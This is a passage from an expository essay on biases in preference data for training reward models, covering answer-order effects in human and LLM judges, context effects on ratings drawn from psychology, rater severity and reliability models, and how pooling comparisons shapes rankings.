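| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 0.94 | 58% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 0.45 | 29% |

A side preference of 0.5 does little harm, but one of 2 shrinks the gap by more than half, whichever side it favors. If half the raters lean strongly toward the first answer and half toward the second, the gap still shrinks, even though the first answer wins half the time overall.

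The shrinkage can also create false differences between groups of answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which language models chose between texts by people and texts by language models. For product descriptions that Llama 3.1 70B had written itself, 72% of its choices depended on presentation order, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models. Its own descriptions won 83% of the choices that didn't depend on order, but only 63% of all choices. Llama therefore seemed to favor its own writing less than other models' writing, but the difference almost disappeared when the analysis excluded the choices that depended on order.

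### Swapping the answers

An LLM judge can compare each pair twice, once in each order, and developers combine the two verdicts in different ways. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) average the verdicts for reinforcement learning, so an answer earns 1 for winning in both orders, a half for winning in one and 0 for losing in both. For DPO, they keep only the pairs where the same answer wins in both orders.

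Averaging over both orders counts a verdict that changes with the order as a tie, with half a win for each item. The expected result is the same as with random order, so the gap shrinks just as much, but the estimate is less noisy.

If the two verdicts are independent, keeping only the consistent pairs cancels the side preference but doubles the gap, because the odds that A rather than B won both are $e^{d+b} \times e^{d-b} = e^{2d}$. A developer could correct for this by halving the gap. In practice, one judge's two verdicts on the same pair are probably not independent, and the gap then won't exactly double. The method also discards a lot of data, including 71% of the pairs in the last row of the table.

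Some judges give a probability for each verdict. Averaging the log-odds across the two presentation orders, instead of the probabilities, recovers the true gap. With a true gap of 1 and a side preference of 2, the log-odds are 3 in one order and −1 in the other, and their average is 1.

### Order effects in machine raters

The size and even the direction of the effect vary between judges. In Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position before and after the two answers swapped places for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time, so the smallest model's figure could be mostly noise. The largest model's figure was mainly a side preference, because the model favored the answer shown first in 94% of those cases, while random choices would have split them evenly.

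The judge in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) instead favored the second answer. It agreed with the human choice 63.03% of the time when the preferred answer came first and 69.30% when it came second. As a single average, this side preference is only 0.14 logits.

Newer models still differ in how presentation order affects their choices. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 language models choose between two persuaders presented in random order. Twelve chose the first persuader 45% to 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

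These rates can understate the side preference, because order matters less when one option is clearly better. If the two options in every pair are equally good, a judge that picks the first one 61% of the time has a side preference of 0.45 logits. If the options are always two logits apart, the same rate implies a side preference of 1 logit.

Xu and colleagues measured a much larger order effect in RRM-7B, a reward model that compares two answers directly. On PPE-IFEval, which tests how well a model recognizes answers that follow instructions, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 29.6% when the answers were swapped. If the correct answer stayed on one side throughout each run, these figures imply a side preference of about 1 logit and an average quality gap of only 0.14 logits.

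The swing was so large because RRM-7B could barely distinguish better answers from worse ones. With the order shuffled, it scored 51.0%, close to chance. If the side preference had been the same but the quality gap had been two logits, reversing the order would have changed its accuracy by only 22 points.

Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers when training their pairwise model, and its scores changed by at most 1.8 points on any of six benchmarks. The scores of the other pairwise models they tested changed by at most 12 points. Shuffling probably helped, but the models also differed in other ways.

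### Reward models that score one answer at a time

An ordinary reward model scores each answer without seeing the other, so swapping their order can't change their scores. The model can still learn an order effect from its labels if order and content are correlated in the training data.

Suppose a developer always shows the old model's answer first and the new model's second. The answers are equally good, but raters favor whichever comes first by 0.5 logits. The old model wins 62% of the comparisons, and the reward model can learn a bonus of half a logit for the old model's style. Policies trained on this reward would drift back toward that style. Randomizing the order prevents this because each style then appears first equally often.

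Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a different kind of position effect in five reward models of this type. They listed several answers in the prompt, had the reward model score each one as a reply, and moved the correct answer around the list. Accuracy varied by 2% to 28% depending on the correct answer's position. The score depended on the wording of the prompt rather than on the order of two separately scored replies, so shuffling the answers in comparison data won't necessarily fix this effect.

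An older model based on DeBERTa showed the largest effects and favored the last option, while the four newer models tended to favor the first. Even in strong models, the effect could vary widely by task. When the options were presented in a sentence, one Skywork model's accuracy on grade-school math differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but the difference was 0.0 on a mix of other reasoning tasks. Fein and colleagues reduced the effect in some models by removing a direction associated with position from the network's internal activity.

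### What we know about human raters

Few studies have measured order effects in people who judge AI answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. On average, the human raters and the LLM judge each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time. This suggests a small order effect, although raters who remembered a pair could have repeated their first verdict.

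The LLM judge in PARIKSHA also used the tie option less often than people did. When human raters had marked both answers as containing made-up information, the judge still chose a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people.

In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a difference of about 0.13 logits. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have favored the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness ratings favored the second answer by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. A real difference in quality could explain this, but the same raters saw both answers when they gave the ratings, so order could have affected the ratings too. Neither dataset shows whether the effect is larger for long answers, or how much it depends on answers seen earlier in the session.

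Developers should randomize the order, record it and estimate b, the preference for the answer shown first. With 10,000 comparisons in random order, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 logits and needs no extra judgments. The training loss can then add b to the score gap when the chosen answer came first and subtract b when it came second. If the data include rater IDs, 400 comparisons per rater are enough to estimate each rater's preference to within about 0.1 logits. For LLM judges, asking in both orders doubles the cost of judging.

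Developers should test a tie option before adopting it. When raters call two answers equal, developers could ask which one they would pick if they had to, showing the answers in opposite orders to different raters. If the raters' picks agree more often than chance, forced choices contain useful information and developers can keep using them. A few thousand judgments should be enough for this test.

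The case for recording order is strong, since it takes almost no effort and some LLM judges have large side preferences. It is much less clear that correcting the shrunken gaps would produce better language models than randomizing the order alone, especially with human raters, whose side preferences appear to be small.

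## Judgments that shift with context (1965 to 1995)

A rater's judgment depends on the order of the answers in a pair and also on the answers the rater saw earlier. An answer that looks excellent after ten poor ones may look ordinary after ten good ones, even if the rater sees one answer at a time. Between 1965 and 1995, psychologists measured such context effects, and some came to doubt that people always have a preference before someone asks for it.

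### Range and rank

In 1965 Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed that people rate an item by its place among the items they have in mind. His range-frequency theory uses two measures of that place. The range value R is how far the item lies between the worst and the best item, and the frequency value F is its percentile rank. The judgment J is a weighted average of the two:

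$$J = wR + (1-w)F, \qquad R = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here s is the item's scale value, N is the number of items, and the worst item has rank 1. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* explains that only the range matters when w is 1 and only the rank when w is 0. Experiments suggest that w is about 0.5, according to *Theories of Contextual Judgement*.

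Suppose a rater sees an answer with a scale value of 2 in one of four batches of five. J runs from 0 to 1, so the rating on a five-point scale is 1 + 4J.

| Batch | Scale values | R | F | Rating of the answer at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Strong | 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Weak, without a brilliant answer | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 4.1 |
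| Strong, without a terrible answer | 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.2 |

The same answer's rating can change by almost two points depending on the batch. Within a batch, the ratings still put the answers in the right order, but ratings from different batches aren't comparable. For example, the answer at 2 gets a rating of 3.5 in the first batch, and the answer at 3 gets the same rating in the second, although it is a full unit better.

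Average ratings are even less informative. Percentile ranks average one half in any batch, so the average judgment depends only on the range values:

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\bar{s} - \text{midpoint}}{\text{range}}$$

The average therefore shows whether most items lie nearer the top or the bottom of their own range, not how good they are. Parducci's *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* describes a 1968 experiment that tested this with money. People turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly larger amounts, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly smaller amounts. Both groups won 14 cents on average. With w at 0.5, the theory predicted average ratings of 4.5 and 3.5, and the observed averages were 4.5 and 3.4. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average rating as high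 as 4.5.

Parducci also worked out what would happen if half of the 21-cent prizes in the first group became 30-cent prizes. People would earn more, but their predicted average rating would fall from 4.5 to 4.0, because every other prize would look smaller. If a new model writes a few brilliant answers, its average rating could fall in the same way.

Parducci lists ten published comparisons, with items as different as squares and lemonade. In all ten, an item near the middle of the range got a lower rating when high values were more common. The difference was 11% to 42% of the scale, or 0.4 to 1.7 points on a five-point scale.

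*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found evidence that context changes how people perceive items, not only how they label them. Making blue items more common shifted where people drew the boundary of "blue", and it also changed how similar the colors looked to people who never had to name them. If the same is true of answers, context could affect paired comparisons as well as ratings.

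### The previous script

Examiners mark scripts one after another, so a script's mark can depend on the scripts before it. Meadows and Billington's review of research on exam marking describes experiments that mostly found contrast effects, in which judgments move away from the previous items. In 1975, student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. Later experiments found that average essays were more affected than very good or very poor ones. Range-frequency theory would predict this, because the shifts it describes vanish at the ends of the range.

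The effect can occur even with short runs and clear marking standards. Practicing teachers who marked science reports showed it after only two reports of contrasting quality. In *Relatively speaking* (2015), 61 clinicians randomly assigned to three groups watched videos of performances, and contrast affected their written comments as well as their scores.

Attempts to prevent contrast effects have mostly failed. Between 1980 and 1984, a group of researchers tried giving markers detailed criteria, explicit warnings and model essays, and sorting the essays by quality before marking. According to Meadows and Billington, the effects persisted each time. They tended to fade after markers had read a number of essays, perhaps because the markers had settled on a standard. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) used a simulation and two experiments to study how few items people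 need to see before they can rate on a scale. If a few are enough, the first answers in a session could affect all the later ratings.

In real exams, the effect can run in the opposite direction. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 146,727 scores, each out of 20, that 88 raters gave to 67,500 essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer assigned the essays to raters at random. Even after the researchers allowed for each student's results on other parts of the test, an essay scored 1.8 points higher when all nine of the rater's previous scores were high than when none were. Such runs are rare, but an essay also scored 0.6 points higher, or 13% of a standard deviation, when four of the previous nine scores were high instead of one.

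This pull toward the previous scores is called assimilation. It ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points across raters and was weaker in experienced ones. However, a rater who is lenient for an afternoon would also give clusters of high scores, so part of the effect may come from changes in the rater's severity rather than from the previous essays.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that tired professionals score semi-automatically and stay close to their last few marks, while subjects in short experiments compare the essays more actively. Other studies of live judging give mixed support. Some found assimilation in the scoring of an American standardized test, where it was weaker after longer pauses, and of gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics. But a study of the US medical licensing exam, using a method similar to Zhao and colleagues' own, found contrast. A developer therefore can't assume either effect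 in a new group of raters.

People who label text for AI notice the effect too. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several very subjective texts in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so the effect probably added noise without favoring any kind of text. If a developer instead has raters score the old model's answers in one session and the new model's in another, the context differs systematically between the models, so the error doesn't average out.

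Language models' ratings also change with context. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models to rate how happy or unhappy they would feel about gaining or losing different sums. When a model rated each sum in a separate prompt, its ratings followed a curve. When it rated several sums in one prompt, its ratings were almost proportional to the amounts. A judge that scores eight answers together may therefore space them differently from one that scores them separately.

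### Anchors, decoys and reversals

An irrelevant number can also shift a judgment, an effect called anchoring. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. A rater who sees an LLM judge's score before giving their own could be anchored by it, and the two scores would then agree more than if the rater had scored independently.

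Anchor items, despite the similar name, are a remedy. An anchor item is an answer with a fixed position that appears in several batches, so that a developer can see how far the ratings have shifted. Developers need anchor items at several levels of quality because a single one can miss the shift. In the first two batches in the table, the answer at 2 moves by a whole point, but the worst and best answers get 1 and 5 both times, so an anchor item at either end would show no shift. Developers should also hide the known scores from raters, or the anchor items may cause anchoring.

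The other options available can also change a choice. In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto added a third option to a pair, one that was clearly worse than one of them but not the other. Suppose answer A is thorough but long and answer B is brief but incomplete. A decoy C could be as long as A but less thorough. Few people choose C, but adding it makes A more popular.

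Luce's choice axiom does not allow A's share to rise when C is added. If A and B each win half the time when only those two are offered, and C then takes 2% of the choices, A's share should fall to 49%. Thurstone's law also rules out a rise if people's impressions of A and B stay the same, because adding C can then only take choices away from A.

Decoys could matter when raters rank several answers at once and developers split the ranking into pairs. If three answers come from one model and one from another, the first model's two weaker answers may act as decoys for its best. But the effect may be small for ordinary text. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it appeared mainly when numbers described the options and usually disappeared with pictures or real products.

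Even the order of two options can depend on the question. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Of 173 students, 127 asked a higher price to sell the risky bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation resembles anchoring. They proposed that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the result away in 1979 but reproduced it.

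Ratings of AI answers might disagree with choices between them for a similar reason. A rater might give the longer answer 5 for its coverage and the shorter one 4, but pick the shorter one when asked which they would rather receive. A developer who turns those ratings into preference pairs would then train the reward model on the opposite of the rater's choice.

### Is there a preference to measure?

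If both questions are reasonable but get opposite answers, it's unclear which one reveals the true preference. In a 1995 paper, Slovic concluded that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse had raised the more extreme possibility that some people have no opinion at all. Their answers to the same political question differed so much from one time to another that they seemed to have none, and Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

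Ghafouri and colleagues looked for constructed preferences and non-attitudes in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar items. In 136 of these cases (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

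The 20% figure is hard to interpret. In 71 of the 136 cases, the chatbot responses differed, so some of the score differences may reflect real differences in quality. The other 65 cases had identical responses, and 44 of those also involved the same chatbot. The researchers do not report how many identical items received similar scores, so the 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is. A robustness check in the same paper used a wider pool of pairs and found 55% inconsistent at the same similarity threshold.

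The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as careless or confused ratings, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled opinion. Their classification is partly circular, because they assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings and then classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

Range-frequency theory suggests another explanation. PRISM's participants opened each conversation by rating responses from up to four chatbots side by side. Under the theory, people rate the worst of four nearly identical greetings very low and the best very high, however small the difference. The person who gave 10, 50 and 100 may have been comparing the greeting with different responses each time. The classification did not take those other responses into account, although PRISM's records would make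 this explanation easy to check.

In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. Ghafouri and colleagues identified seven pairs of similar requests and judged three to be equivalent. For those three, 71% of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help tampering with a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. This is better evidence than the PRISM cases, but it includes only three pairs, and a single researcher judged whether they were equivalent. A follow-up survey had only 15 participants, about two of whom changed a score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

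### What the filter removed

The finding that filtering raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels also needs a closer look, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not base the filter on repeated items. Instead, they grouped PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of requests that the same person had rated. They then split the raters at the median of this measure.

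This measure can penalize careful judgment. Someone who gives 90 to a request for ways to hide self-harm and 10 to a request for ways to help a friend who self-harms will look less consistent than someone who gives both 90 because they mention self-harm. Unsurprisingly, then, the "consistent" half rated requests as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the other half of the raters would raise the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points.

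To test the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the filter they recommend, which keeps the consistent half, flipped about 11% of labels. The 18.6% figure probably adds both counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

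Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a better noise model could absorb the inconsistency. They reply that the inconsistency is not symmetric, because less consistent raters are also more permissive, but a model that estimates each rater's severity could absorb much of that difference. Another objection is that raters were not paying attention, but the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. The researchers accept that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets or whether it affects the final language model. They did not train a reward model on filtered and unfiltered data, so their results don't show that filtering would help.

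Inconsistent choices can still contain useful information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. A rater who favors one answer 80% of the time will also agree with their own earlier choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and the Bradley–Terry model represents that preference as a gap of 1.4 logits. Agreement was lower when people had called an answer only "slightly better". The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, which gives cleaner labels but reveals little about close calls.

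A rater with no opinion and a rater who considers two answers equally good will both agree with themselves about half the time. We can't tell them apart by repeating the question, but for a single pair of answers the difference may not matter, since neither rater's choices favor one answer over the other. Preferences that raters construct when asked are a bigger problem, because everyone who sees the same wording may construct the same preference.

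### Changing the question

If the question helps to form the preference, developers can influence preferences by changing how they ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. People compared two short drives in which the vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They could judge the drives by total points or by how close the moves were to the best possible play. The researchers tried to steer them toward one rule or the other without changing the scoring.

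For both rules, showing people the relevant totals or training them in the rule made their choices follow it closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some rules and settings but not for others. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another. The training did not carry over for one of the rules, possibly because the task was tiring.

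The experiments show that people with the same goals can make different choices after different instructions. The researchers could check which rule people followed because the game had a known scoring system, but there is no such system for judging whether a reply is tactful. Training raters to apply a rule might make their choices more consistent even if the rule is a bad one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could also change which answers raters prefer by affecting their emotional state. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not remove the error. The paper offers five testable predictions but no data, and most public evidence of distress comes from content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot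 answers.

Developers who collect ratings should mix answers from all models in random order, record the order, and start every rater with the same varied set of practice answers. In a project with 10,000 ratings, they could add five anchor items to every block of 100, for 500 extra ratings, and have raters repeat ten blocks of 50, half in the original order and half reshuffled, for another 500. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes the logic of the repeats. If ratings change more when the order changes, the previous items are affecting them, while changes within the same order have other causes. At 50 cents a rating, the anchor items and repeats would add $500 to a $5,000 project.

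Developers who collect choices should have raters also rate a few hundred of the same pairs, to see how often the two methods disagree. Decades of experiments provide strong evidence that context has large effects on ratings. The size of these effects in reward data is unknown, and no one has yet shown that correcting for them produces a better reward model.

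## What a comparison removes from the rater (1978)

Context changes how one rater judges an answer, but raters also differ from one another, most obviously in how severe they are. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train the reward model without data on who made each choice. The best justification for this is that comparing two answers completely removes the effect of the rater's severity, as a psychometrician showed in 1978, although other differences between raters remain.

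### Severity in a yes-or-no judgment

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, described a model of intelligence tests from a book published the year before. The odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability multiplied by the easiness of the question. The same model can describe a rater who passes or fails answers. The answer takes the place of the person being tested, and a severe rater is like a hard question. If answer A has scale value $q_A$ and the rater has severity $s$, both in logits, then

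$$P(A \text{ passes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - s)}}$$

The two bread answers, A and B, have scale values of 1.2 and 0.4. A rater with a severity of 0 passes A 77% of the time and B 60%, while a rater with a severity of 2 passes A 31% and B 17%. If the lenient rater sees only B and the severe rater sees only A, the worse answer passes almost twice as often as the better one.

### How severity cancels

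In 1978, David Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, considered what happens when the same person judges both items. If both answers pass or both fail, the rater's verdicts don't show which is better. If exactly one passes, the odds that it is A are

$$\frac{P(A \text{ passes})\,P(B \text{ fails})}{P(A \text{ fails})\,P(B \text{ passes})} = \frac{e^{q_A - s}}{e^{q_B - s}} = e^{q_A - q_B}$$

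The rater's severity cancels out, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. The lenient rater passes only A 30.8% of the time and only B 13.9%. The severe rater passes only A 25.8% of the time and only B 11.6%. For both raters, when exactly one of the two passes, it is A 69% of the time.

Severity also cancels when the rater compares the answers directly, if it lowers the rater's impression of each by the same amount. Thurstone had noticed that a generous mood improves both impressions, but treated this as a correlation between them. Andrich gave the mood its own parameter, which the comparison removes, and suggested that this helps explain why Thurstone's assumption of zero correlation had worked so well.

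This is a strong argument for pooling comparisons from different raters. Severity cancels exactly, however much it varies between raters, so nobody has to estimate it. A developer can send any pair to any rater, whereas ratings from different raters need a correction for severity before they can be compared.

Random error also does limited harm. If a fifth of all votes are coin flips, A's win rate falls from 69% to 65% and its estimated lead from 0.8 to 0.63 logits. But the answers keep their order, and more votes make the estimate more precise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a more general result. Under mild conditions, pooled comparisons rank the answers by their average value to the raters if raters' departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer.

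Andrich warned that independence from the choice of raters is only a hypothesis until someone checks it. Two random halves of one group should agree anyway, so the useful check compares groups known to differ. Howard Wainer and colleagues had done this in 1978 with descriptions of life-changing events. They found 51 events with the same relative positions in four communities, then had two groups of students compare five of them in pairs. The students' scale values matched the earlier ones after an adjustment to the scale's zero and unit.

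That result is encouraging, but all 51 events had already shown consistent positions across groups. Jansen (1984) also objected, in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, that Andrich's argument relies on a hidden and restrictive assumption about the people judging. The unit differed between the two groups of students, so unlike severity, it had not canceled.

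### What the comparison leaves in

The unit depends on discrimination, which is how sharply a rater's choices respond to a difference in quality. A rater with discrimination $a$ chooses the better of two answers with log-odds $a \times d$, where $d$ is the true gap in quality. Suppose half the votes come from a rater with discrimination 2 and half from a rater with discrimination 0.5.

| True gap (logits) | Sharp rater picks the better answer | Blunt rater picks the better answer | Pooled | Gap estimated from the pooled votes |
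|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 65% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.79 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% | 91% | 2.28 |

Pooling a sharp rater with a blunt one makes a gap of three logits look only about twice as large as a gap of one. When the gap is wide, the sharp rater already picks the better option almost every time, so the blunt rater's mistakes determine the pooled percentage. This distortion affects PPO and GRPO but not best-of-n.

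The ranking of answers can change if sharp and blunt raters judge different kinds of pairs. If experts with a discrimination of 2 judge pairs that differ in accuracy, and crowd workers with a discrimination of 0.5 judge pairs that differ in style, the reward model will learn to weight a unit of accuracy four times as much as a unit of style, even if the two matter equally. An answer one unit more accurate but two units worse in style than another should then lose by one logit, but the reward model will score it one logit higher.

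Side preferences and tie thresholds don't cancel either. A preference for the first position helps only one of the two answers. When developers delete ties, a rater's tie threshold affects how many votes that rater contributes. Under Rao and Kupper's model, a rater with a threshold of 0.2 logits picks a winner between the bread answers 91% of the time, while a rater with a threshold of 2 logits does so 29% of the time. The first rater therefore gets about three times as much influence.

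The most important difference between raters may be how much weight they give each quality. Suppose answer A is one unit more accurate than B, and B is one unit warmer. A rater who counts accuracy double prefers A by one logit, and one who counts warmth double prefers B by one logit. Their pooled votes split evenly, like those of the raters who wanted answers of different lengths. Andrich set aside such personal tastes because he considered them less likely with test questions than with things like food. Chatbot answers are probably more like food than like test questions in this respect.

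### Models with a parameter for each rater

If developers record who made each choice, they can estimate some of these differences. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced Crowd-BT, which estimates each rater's reliability along with the item scores. In Crowd-BT, each rater has a probability η of reporting the verdict that the Bradley–Terry model would produce, and otherwise reports the opposite. η is 1 for an ideal rater, 0.5 for one who guesses and 0 for one who always reports the opposite verdict.

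Other models change the discrimination instead. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each rater a different amount of noise in Thurstone's law. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) puts a number between 0 and 1 into the Bradley–Terry formula to represent a rater's commitment to the task, where 0 means random labels.

Carelessness and low discrimination affect accuracy differently when the gap between two answers is wide. A rater who flips a coin half the time picks the better answer at most 75% of the time, however wide the gap. A rater with a discrimination of 0.5 reaches 95% when the gap is six logits. Comparisons with wide gaps are therefore the best way to tell a careless rater from one who can't see small differences.

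Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model carelessness. Rater r judges properly with probability $q_r$ and otherwise flips a coin:

$$P(r \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = q_r\,\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} + \frac{1 - q_r}{2}$$

The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current scores to compute the probability that each vote is a proper judgment. For a rater with $q_r = 0.5$ and the two bread answers, a vote for A has a 58% chance of being proper and a vote for B a 38% chance. It then updates the scores, weighting each vote by that probability, and raises $q_r$ for raters whose votes are likely to be proper.

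They repeatedly drew random samples from several datasets and checked how often each method picked the same best item as it did from the full data. The first three rows of the table use judgments of compressed images, and the last two use judgments of chatbots.

| Data | Bradley–Terry without rater parameters | Crowd-BT | Aczel and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, unscreened raters | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
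| Images, all raters | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| Images, screened raters | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| HUMAINE | 97.3% | 85.6% | 97.5% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new model helps a lot when many raters are unreliable, but very little when the developer has already screened them. On the two chatbot datasets, it barely improved on a model with no rater parameters. The test also measures stability more than accuracy, since a method can pick the same wrong winner every time. The one better piece of evidence comes from the unscreened image data, where the original image should have ranked above its compressed versions and only the new model put it first.

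The poor results for Crowd-BT are weak evidence against its formula. For any rater with an η of at least 0.5, setting $q_r = 2η - 1$ makes the two models identical. The difference in results must come from the fitting, and Aczel and colleagues used a Google implementation that appears to be a simplified version of Crowd-BT.

Researchers are now applying the idea to language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates rater reliability and true preferences together, then uses the results to weight each example in policy training. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling fits an average rater who may not match any real one. It estimates a calibration for each rater and pulls it toward the group's average, a method called shrinkage, which keeps a few odd votes from making a rater look exceptional. Suppose one rater's discrimination appears to be 2,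 with a standard error of 0.5, and the average across raters is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the standard error equals the standard deviation, the estimate and the group average get equal weight, and shrinkage gives 1.5.

### Do comparisons beat ratings?

If severity were the main problem, reward models trained on comparisons should beat those trained on ratings. HelpSteer2 allows a direct test because the same raters scored each answer's helpfulness and then chose between the two answers. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of data and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. The best model trained only on comparisons, which used the multiplied loss, scored 92.7%.

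That difference is too small to mean anything. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons did better, and reached 94.1% after the researchers extrapolated the change in the network's weights. Ratings and comparisons therefore seem to contain partly different information. Converting the ratings into comparisons had worked less well in early experiments.

But this was an easy test for ratings because each rater scored both answers to a prompt. A severe rater lowered both scores, so severity largely canceled out of the difference. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Ratings would probably do worse if different raters scored the two answers.

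A comparison removes the rater's severity, but it also removes absolute quality, which ratings preserve. Wang and colleagues found that scores from their model trained on ratings usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, while scores from their best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

### Errors to remove or values to represent?

Models of rater reliability treat disagreement as error. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer concise answers and 20% always prefer detailed ones. Ordinary pooling puts concise answers 1.4 logits ahead. Aczel and colleagues' model would treat the minority's votes as coin flips, which would make the lead much wider. Crowd-BT could count those votes as support for concise answers, because its reliability parameter η can fall below one half.

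Pluralists object that the minority may be judging well. They argue that people value accuracy, warmth and brevity differently, and that the system should represent those differences. Filtering for agreement can hide them. In HelpSteer2, agreement between raters' preferences was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues discarded outlying judgments and contested pairs. Discarding these would raise agreement whether they reflected mistakes or minority tastes.

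Pooling also settles disagreements by a particular voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. This rule doesn't always follow the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Share won against the other two | Borda count |
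|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, and there is no cycle, so a single score could represent every majority preference. But the Bradley–Terry model puts B about 0.3 logits above A, because B does so well against C. Without C, A would have come first. The answers a language model happens to produce can therefore influence which kind of answer the reward model favors.

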